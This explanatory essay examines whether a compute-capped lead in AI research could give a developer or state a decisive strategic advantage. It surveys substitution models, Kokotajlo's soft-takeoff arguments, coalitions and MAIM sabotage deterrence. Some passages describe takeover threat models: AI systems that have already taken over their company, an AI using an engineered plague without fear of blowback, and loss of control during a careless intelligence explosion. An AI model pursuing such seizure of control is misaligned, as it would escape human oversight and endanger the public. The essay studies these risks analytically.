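# Whether a Capped Lead Between AI Developers Can Be Decisive

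## What a capped lead is and what would make it decisive

A capped lead is an advantage in AI research that stops growing at a modest multiple because the developer in front runs short of something that better AI cannot supply. The usual candidate is compute, the chip time that developers spend on training models, running them, and doing the experiments that show which ideas work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the debate about AI that improves AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at intellectual work could design better machines, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion. If it has no ceiling, the developer that sets it off first ends up far ahead of everyone, and few people doubt that such a lead would matter, but it is much less obvious whether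 a capped lead would.

Part of the feedback loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

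Suppose the leading AI developer does AI research three times as effectively as its nearest rival, the laggard, and a shortage of compute keeps this advantage at threefold however good the leader's AI becomes. The effect of this advantage depends first on how one measures a lead.

### Speed, distance and time

The research effectiveness ratio is how many times more AI research progress the leader makes per month than the laggard. The capability ratio is how many times better the leader's technology is at a given moment, on some stated measure. The time lead is how long the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level. Arguments about AI races often conflate these three quantities, which do not rise and fall together.

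Suppose the two developers start with equal capability. The leader doubles its capability every two months and the laggard every six, so the leader doubles three times for each time the laggard does.

| Months since the start | Research effectiveness ratio | Capability ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 12 months |
| 12 | 3 | 16 | 24 months |

The ratio of speeds never changes, yet after a year the leader's technology is sixteen times better and the laggard is two years behind. A cap on speed therefore doesn't limit how far ahead the leader can get, at least while the laggard has to make all its progress alone. In practice it rarely does, because technology spreads to rivals through publication, trade, copying, staff movement and theft, a process called diffusion.

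A lead can also grow in capability while staying the same in time and research effectiveness. Suppose two developers work at the same speed, with one six months ahead. If both double their capability every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If AI then speeds both up until they double every month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, a factor of 64. Ord argues that, for self-improving AI in general, faster progress widens the capability gap to a rival a few months behind and so makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

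A capability ratio also means little unless the measure is specified. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best models' advantage has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by the compute needed to match a human expert, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of compute. A developer six months ahead on these trends would be four times better by the first measure and about 1.3 times better by the second.

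### Why the ratio might have a ceiling

The simplest argument for a cap comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose a research project takes three months, and one of those months cannot be shortened, perhaps because a training run takes that long. If AI does the other two months' work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.2 months, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.02 months, a speed-up of 2.94 times. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the one month, so the project can never go more than three times as fast. In general, if a share *s* of the work cannot be sped up, the maximum speed-up is 1/*s*.

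Amdahl's law is strict. It treats research as a chain of steps in fixed proportions, so that plenty of quick work can never make up for a scarcity of slow work. Economists have a looser tool, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

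Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above one, compute and labour are substitutes, so a developer can make up for scarce chips with more labour. If σ is below one, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so fixed compute limits the pace of progress however much labour is added.

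Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, ρ is −0.4 and compute is fixed at 1. Because the exponent is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. It is about 0.4 at ten times the original labour and about 0.06 at a thousand times. Progress is therefore 2.4 times faster with ten times the labour, 3.9 times faster with a hundred times, and 4.9 times faster with a thousand times. With unlimited labour, it is 0.5^(1/−0.4), or about 5.7, times faster. The value −0.4 comes from an estimate of how labour and capital substitute for each other in American manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out.

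Small changes in the exponent move the ceiling a great deal.

| Exponent ρ | Maximum speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

The 5.7 limits how much faster a developer can do research than it did before. If two developers both have as much AI labour as they can use, each does research at 5.7 times the rate set by its own compute, so the 5.7 cancels and the ratio between them is the ratio of their compute. A leader with three times the chips does three times the research, and a leader with the same number of chips does no more than its rival. The advantage from better AI starts to shrink well before that limit. With equal compute, a leader with 1,000 times the original labour does only about 24% more research than a laggard with 100 times.

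Two things complicate this result, and they pull in opposite directions. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, so growth models usually assume that progress rises less than proportionally with research output. If progress rises with the square root of research, for instance, three times the research gives about 1.7 times the progress. But choosing better experiments works like having extra compute. The strongest model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. A developer with better judgement about experiments would therefore have an advantage over another with the same chips. The tasks ran for 40 hours on a single chip, so it is hard to tell how much this matters at the frontier.

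### How strongly compute limits AI research

All of this depends on whether compute and thinking labour are complements in AI research. The main attempt to measure this is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much more compute per employee the firms bought as this happened. They got 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes easily for compute and that the cap does not exist.

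A second estimate used the same four firms and years, but under the assumption that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current models, so that the compute needed for each one grows with the models. The elasticity then came out at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

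So the answer reverses depending on the specification, and 27 observations are too few to show which specification is right. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI in 2024 spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming a constant number of frontier-scale experiments, although the calculation is meant to estimate the effect of changing that number. The ratio itself is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The two figures may define research compute differently, but the gap between one to three and nine to one is large. Whitfill and Wu are both co-authors of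 the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can learn from small experiments what works in big models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because small experiments may reveal little about the frontier, yet researchers already extrapolate from very small scales with some success. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that many of the measured gains in software come from a few changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, a developer short of chips would struggle to find those changes, which would favour a hard cap.

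Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the real ceiling is well above six. In its note on compute bottlenecks, it points out that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. And more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that the number of frontier-scale experiments stays fixed. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is strong evidence against the extreme case where labour cannot replace experiments at all, but weaker against a moderate bottleneck, because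 the leading companies were doubling or tripling their staff each year and the extra people may have made up for the missing experiments.

Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies a maximum speed-up of roughly thirty times or more. It bases this range mainly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible. That judgement may be right, but it isn't a measurement, and Forethought describes the note as rough.

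A cap set by tasks only humans can do is less certain than one set by compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most research a developer can do when people must still do a share *h* of tasks and AI labour is unlimited. The maximum is *h* raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), as a multiple of what the people could do alone. If a third of tasks are left to humans and σ is zero, the multiple is three, as in Amdahl's law. It rises to about 17 at Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 and about 640 at the top of the range, 0.83.

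The human share also shrinks as AI improves. On the baseline figures, each doubling of cumulative research raises this ceiling about elevenfold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it cannot rule out a cap caused by limited compute. An argument that the research effectiveness ratio will stay near three for long should therefore rest mainly on chips, which software cannot produce quickly. Even then, three is a defensible but unproven assumption.

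### What "decisive" means

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition: a developer or state has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so a state could have such an advantage and never use it, out of scruple, caution or disagreement at home. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but that many of the factors that hold people back would not restrain an artificial system.

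A leader's restraint does little to reassure a rival that cannot count on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which covers how the United States might reassure other countries, uses "trampling" for their fear that the United States would use an AI-enabled advantage to threaten their survival. It defines a decisive strategic advantage slightly differently from Bostrom, as securing one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keeping that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the winner of an AI race to neutralise its opponents' defences quickly, with little or no loss to itself.

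Much looser uses of "decisive" are also common and cause a good deal of confusion. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, "such as in cyberspace", which may mean only supremacy in a single field. Winning a war against one opponent is a bigger achievement, but it leaves every other state undefeated. Coercion can require less than victory, because the rival only has to believe that refusing would be worse for it than giving way, and it may give way on only one issue.

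A country might become economically dominant without violence. In the extreme version that Forethought considers, the leading country grows until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a milder standard, "decisive economic advantage", which means a lead that reinforces itself until the rival can no longer restore the balance.

A threefold lead could easily be decisive in one of these senses and useless in another. AI that finds software flaws three times as fast might win a contest over computer networks but do nothing to stop a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who believe in a race for world domination need there to be some level of AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level behind.

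People who accept the cap disagree about whether a capped lead can be decisive. Some think a modest lead is enough, because a few-fold advantage in research, or a few months' lead during very fast progress, can produce technology the laggard can't defend against. Others think rivals can offset the lead by copying the leader's advances, spending more on defence, or threatening sabotage and retaliation. A third group thinks a capped lead is decisive only if it compounds, so that each month's advantage makes the next month's larger and the laggard loses the means to catch up.

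## The case that a modest lead is enough

People who think a modest lead is enough usually measure it in time. They argue that when technology advances very quickly, a few months can separate two rivals as widely as thirty years once did.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the fullest version of this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was replying to people who expected AI to develop gradually across many competing projects and concluded that no project could dominate because others would always be close behind. He accepted their picture of the future, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

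### The thirty-year comparison

Kokotajlo starts from Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in points and P is the probability of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of winning, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Kokotajlo applies the scale to states at war. He places 1939 Germany about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg, which would make Germany's odds against Luxembourg a hundred to one or better. He places the 1941 Axis powers about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15% chance of winning.

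On the same scale, he guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910. More generally, he claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.

His evidence is mostly naval and colonial. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, in his sense that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Newer ships overtook those steamships about a decade later. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer ones. On land, he says, any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. These examples make the claim plausible, but the ratings are guesses. Chess ratings come from large numbers of games, whereas great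 powers seldom fight each other and cannot be tested against their earlier selves.

If AI makes progress ten times faster, three years bring as much change as thirty did before, and if it makes progress a hundred times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) are enough. This assumes that the lead a state needs shrinks in exact proportion to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) calls that a "plausible conjecture". He supports it by arguing that a thirty-year lead was probably not enough for much of human history but became enough once industrialisation had sped up progress.

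The conversion makes short leads depend heavily on very fast progress.

| Time lead | Pace needed for the lead to equal thirty years |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 120 times |
| 6 months | 60 times |
| 12 months | 30 times |
| 24 months | 15 times |
| 36 months | 10 times |

Kokotajlo makes a mistake in his own scenario. He imagines a leader whose one-year lead narrows to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That would require a pace 30 to 300 times as fast. At Christiano's 10 to 100 times, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so the lead passes the thirty-year mark only in the upper part of his range.

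The argument doesn't require the leader to do research faster than the laggard. If both developers sped up sixtyfold, with a research effectiveness ratio of exactly one, a six-month gap between them would still amount to thirty years of historical progress. A cap on the ratio therefore doesn't defeat the argument. But the compute shortage that causes the cap may also limit everyone's pace. Epoch AI's estimate implies that scarce chips would stop AI research from going more than 5.7 times faster. If technology in general sped up no more than that, the leader would need to be more than five years ahead to have the same thirty-year advantage. Under Forethought's ceiling of about thirty times, a one-year lead would be enough. These ceilings are only a rough guide because they apply to AI software and not to technology as a whole, but someone who relies on the cap can't simply assume a hundredfold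 acceleration as well.

### Keeping discoveries secret

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project can become strong enough to defeat the rest of the world without first out-innovating it. In the model, each project makes discoveries, chooses whether to publish them, and can use everything published plus whatever it has kept to itself.

Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a month and hides them all, while everyone else makes 90 and publishes them. The leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries but can use 100 new ones a month, while everyone else can use 90. After three years the leader has 360 discoveries that nobody else has. Kokotajlo adds that the gap would widen faster if each discovery sped up the search for the next. However, 360 discoveries are only four months of everyone else's output, and in 2021 he withdrew the inference that a growing hoard of discoveries means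 a growing lead in time.

The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because leaking and spying still depend on people working inside ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He notes that Britain's laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But he thinks a single AI project would leak far less than a whole economy and, if it moved fast, would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

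A project that keeps its best work secret gives up some of the income it could earn by selling it. Kokotajlo thought investors or a rich parent company could cover a project's losses for about five years, as Google's parent company was then doing for DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. But if AI is making the economy boom, competitors that sell their technology can soon outspend a project that doesn't, and investors who could afford the project one year may be poor by comparison three years later. A government can fund a secret project more easily because it can tax the booming economy.

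Kokotajlo also considers whether the laggards could pool their discoveries and shut the leader out. He thinks such a coalition would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition that did succeed would itself be capable of domination. His point about talent fits poorly with a capped lead. If chips limit research, rivals gain by combining their chips, which is easier to arrange than bringing their best researchers together.

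### Whether thirty years was ever enough

If the Germany of 1939 were moved back to 1910, it would lose much of its strength because it relied on imports that the world of 1910 could not or would not supply. Tsarist Russia, for example, would not have sent the goods that the Soviet Union delivered up to 1941, and a blockade would have cut off others. On this objection, even a thirty-year technological advantage exists only with the trade and supplies that support it.

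The reply is that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy failed, and could then have run on European industry. Even without a quick victory, it could have reorganised its economy within a year or two and tried again. But Germany did not have enough fuel and munitions in reserve to complete such a conquest. The factories of 1910 could not have made fuel and steel in the quantity or quality its army needed, so its tanks might have run out of fuel even if they had beaten every army they met.

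The objection seems strong against the claim that Germany could have held the whole world, but weaker against the claim that no army of 1910 could have stopped it in battle. It is less clear how far the objection applies to AI. An AI leader stays in its own time and keeps its suppliers and trading partners, so it would not be suddenly isolated like a country sent back to 1910. But the Germany of the thought experiment arrives with its tanks already built, while an AI leader that designs weapons thirty years ahead of its rivals must still find the materials and build the factories to make them.

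Afghanistan is a real case with a technological gap of roughly the right size. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. American forces had overwhelming superiority, yet the war ended in political defeat. A side with a thirty-year technological lead can win battles without gaining control of the country, let alone the world.

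The states in the thirty-year comparison were already among the largest powers on earth, whereas an AI company might spend a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. It would have to double in size about seventeen times to match the world economy, and the comparison doesn't show how a small actor would do that. Kokotajlo's 2021 review quotes Christiano agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano did not extend this to companies. Kokotajlo answers that small groups have often gained control of large ones, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, and that a company might capture its own government by lobbying instead of fighting it.

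### What prominent advocates claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes two claims about how long a lead must be in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The first is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. At just over ten times the historical pace, a lead of two or three years would match the gap with Iraq, but a lead of one year would fall well short. Like Kokotajlo's conversion, this claim does not depend on the leader's research advantage growing.

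Aschenbrenner's second claim is that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Months would then separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI, and the leader might shut down rival militaries by hacking them. In such a race, bottlenecks do not hold the leader back, and he expects whoever is ahead to pull away irreversibly. So this claim does not support the view that a capped lead is enough.

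Even Aschenbrenner warns in his essay that with a lead of only two months, both sides would race through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, and new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence between them. He thinks a narrow win would probably be "a pyrrhic victory" and wants a lead of about two years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more tentative. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. He argues that if China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. He says it is unclear whether that would last, but sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. The lead he describes therefore compounds and is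 not capped. He also says that if China reached parity in AI, its industrial base and focus on military uses might still give it a commanding lead. By that reasoning, those strengths could also outweigh a small American lead in AI.

Advocates of racing seldom explicitly claim a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei's phrase in another essay is "robust military superiority", which is far less than world domination.

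Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the most specific figures. It says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. New abilities that American models gained in 2028 would reach China only in 2029 or 2030. The company argues that this would give democracies better cyber defences, a deterrent against aggression, more leverage in negotiations with Beijing and time to set rules for AI. The paper does not claim that the United States could disarm China, and it rejects the idea of a "finish line" after which one side has won.

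The lead in that scenario is also growing. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more chips allow more experiments. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, far more than a threefold cap would allow. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. The company would gain commercially from both policies it recommends, so its forecast needs outside checks.

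Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at roughly sevenfold. If those figures are right, a large advantage in chips has so far produced a fairly short lead. For such a lead to equal thirty years of progress at the industrial-era pace, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times faster. The gap may be shrinking. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing it rapidly through distillation. Distillation complicates Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy, because a company can keep its research methods perfectly secret and still let rivals gain much of their value by selling access to the finished model.

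Amadori and colleagues find that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate base their statements on the same assumption, that any gap widens once AI does AI research. They quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Someone who accepts a cap on the lead cannot rely on this assumption. They must instead argue that the leader can turn its head start into dominance, which needs either very fast progress or a lead of years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too.

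### A small edge where attack is easier

Kaj Sotala offers a way around that difficulty in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, an AI may need only a "relatively small edge in some crucial competency" to take over. His example is biological warfare. An engineered plague can be cheap to make and very expensive to contain. If the attacker keeps releasing new variants, the defenders must produce and distribute a new vaccine each time, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

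This argument fits a capped lead better than Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's because it requires neither a thirty-year gap nor a rising research effectiveness ratio. It depends on the leader finding a weapon of that kind before the laggard finds a defence. It is also weaker than it first seems, because Sotala adds that an attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards. He says states generally avoid using pandemics as weapons partly because they spread back to whoever starts them. An AI with no body to infect might not be deterred by this, although it could still need people to run the power stations.

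## The case that rivals can offset a capped lead

On this view, a laggard whose AI is only a few times weaker than the leader's can always respond. It can repair its networks and design countermeasures with that AI, join forces with other laggards, or interfere with the leader's work before the lead grows large.

The argument works only if the laggard stays no more than a few times weaker than the leader, and a cap on research speed does not ensure that. A leader that stays three times as fast can still be sixteen times ahead after a year. Something else, usually diffusion, has to keep the gap small.

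Kokotajlo, who had argued against the position in 2019, later gave a good reason to expect this. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares AI projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind supplies 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the gap in distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for public discoveries, which every project can use. If the world sped up tenfold, the four-month hoard of secret discoveries in his earlier model would be worth only about 12 days.

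### Combining against the leader

Suppose a leader faces four rivals, each a third as strong as it is. If the four pool everything and waste nothing, they have 4/3 of the leader's strength, while three would only match it. In general, if the leader is n times as strong as each rival, more than n rivals must combine to exceed its strength. A leader eleven times as strong as each rival could therefore hold off ten of them and match eleven.

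Together, the four rivals do only slightly more research than the leader, and duplicated work can erase that margin. Suppose a share *d* of each rival's research duplicates what the other three do, perhaps because each builds its own version of the same training software. The four then produce (4 − 3*d*)/3 times as much distinct research as the leader. If a third of their work overlaps, they only equal the leader, and if half of it does, they produce 0.83 times as much. The leader's teams also duplicate work, but the leader can order them to stop.

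Members may also withhold some discoveries from each other, since they will probably compete again once the leader is no longer a threat. If each member gives the others a share *s* of its distinct findings, it can use its own third plus *s*(1 − *d*) from its partners.

| Duplicated share of research | Share of distinct findings exchanged | Research each member can use (leader = 1) |
|---|---|---|
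| 0% | 100% | 1.33 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.73 |
| any | 0% | 0.33 |

So a coalition that looks a third stronger than the leader on paper falls behind it with fairly ordinary amounts of waste and secrecy.

Distrust can break the coalition. If one of the four members leaves, the remaining three can at best equal the leader. If the defector joins the leader, the leader's side outmatches the coalition 4 to 3. The leader therefore has to win over only one member, and it can offer access to better AI than the coalition has.

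Kokotajlo also expects a large coalition to leak more to the leader than the leader leaks to it, because a coalition contains many people and organisations that might give away or sell its secrets. If a quarter of the four rivals' pooled research reaches the leader, the rivals lose their advantage. He adds that the second to tenth most powerful states could usually defeat the strongest state if they worked together, but they seldom try. He expects two or three blocs of nearly equal strength instead of one coalition against the leader. That outcome weakens the coalition argument less than it seems to, because no bloc could dominate the others.

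A coalition that wants only to avoid defeat may just need to make an attack not worth launching. That may take much less research than matching everything the leader invents.

### When the leader is a company

The arithmetic is less favorable to a company than to a state. A company three times as strong as each of its four rivals has only 43% of the five firms' combined strength, and the five together are a small part of the world economy. This is roughly why Paul Christiano thinks a major state could pull ahead but a company probably could not. He argues that a project with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, at which point it would be a coalition of states.

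Kokotajlo answered that a company could capture its own government instead of fighting it. In his 2021 review, he usually assumes that AI systems the company built or bought have already taken over the company. He also thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

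Foreign coalitions offer little protection against a takeover from within. Legislators, judges, officials and competitors in the company's own country would have to stop it, and they may not notice in time. But a company that captures a government gets only that government's position in the world. If a capped lead is not enough for the United States to dominate China, it is not enough for a company that controls the United States either. Kokotajlo therefore answers the objection that companies are too small, but leaves open whether the state they capture could defeat other states.

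Governments can also exert control over companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the American government can buy strategic capabilities from independent AI companies, and that it has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that a company and its government are closer than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A company that gets ahead may therefore provoke the same reaction abroad as a state would.

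### Rivals only slightly behind

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumption that being one step ahead is enough to dominate. If AI progress comes in numbered levels, AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. AI that could easily defeat a country with today's systems might therefore fail against a country whose systems are only slightly less advanced. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI always remains nearly as good.

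The example of levels 30 and 15 also shows how much depends on the laggard's ability to copy. If two developers start from zero and one climbs twice as fast, the slower one is at level 15 when the faster one reaches level 30. If one climbs three times as fast, the slower one is only at level 10. So if each side had to climb alone and the race lasted long enough, even a modest cap would allow a gap that the paper treats as potentially decisive.

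The paper gives several reasons why the laggard would not be alone. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward when extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, and followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, claims that AI leads close within months, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and when both systems score near the top of a test's scale, a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in ability.

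Another argument is that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. The paper describes this view, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. Using AI to design a better drone does not provide the capacity to build a million of them, and robotics has progressed slowly compared with software. If this is right, a laggard with more factories could make up for some of its weakness in AI. The argument is strongest over the next few years and weakens if AI becomes able to build and run factories.

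The paper also argues that if a leader tries to escape the cap through an intelligence explosion, fast, careless development makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI. In that case no country has the advantage, not even the one that built it.

These doubts change the case for racing. The paper represents each side's choice with payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

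| Own choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, on the assumptions of people who favour racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with extra danger and a less certain advantage | 3 | 1 |

On the original assumptions, racing is better whatever the rival does. After the corrections, racing against a rival that holds back gains nothing, so two cautious countries have no reason to start, although each would still race if it were certain that the other would. But the table doesn't fully reflect the paper's own argument. If racing may not bring dominance, a country that holds back while its rival races should expect more than zero. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would also be the better choice against a rival that races.

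Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that a state can be "merely much more powerful" than its opponents and still fail to get the political outcome it wants, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq as well as Afghanistan. These wars are better evidence about occupying a country than about defeating one. Mateusz accepts that an advantage short of decisive could still be valuable. It might ensure eventual victory, with sizable losses, in a war against China and its partners, or a stronger position in negotiations that still required compromise.

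### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A laggard may also be able to stop the leader's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each state expects the others to respond this way, so none makes the attempt.

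The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on threatening to prevent an advantage rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that large AI projects are currently easy to disrupt because they have poor security, they need enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and a powerful state could block their supply of advanced chips for months or years.

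In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. Both sides can clearly see a missile launch, and each knows that enough of its own weapons will survive to strike back. AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, so a leader can keep advancing. A state may not know how capable its rival's systems are, and an attack may only delay the project while the leader rebuilds or moves the work elsewhere.

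Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't depend on a surviving retaliatory force, because the saboteur acts first. They propose that the trigger be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They don't think this line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

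#### Detection

A state can err by attacking a harmless project or by overlooking a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of the first error, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it is racing ahead. A state could make the second error by missing a new model architecture. The model DeepSeek released in January 2025 cost much less than American ones, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Counting chips would not have warned them, though closer spying might have. But the secrets that show how far a rival has progressed often also help the spy's country catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat all such spying as hostile.

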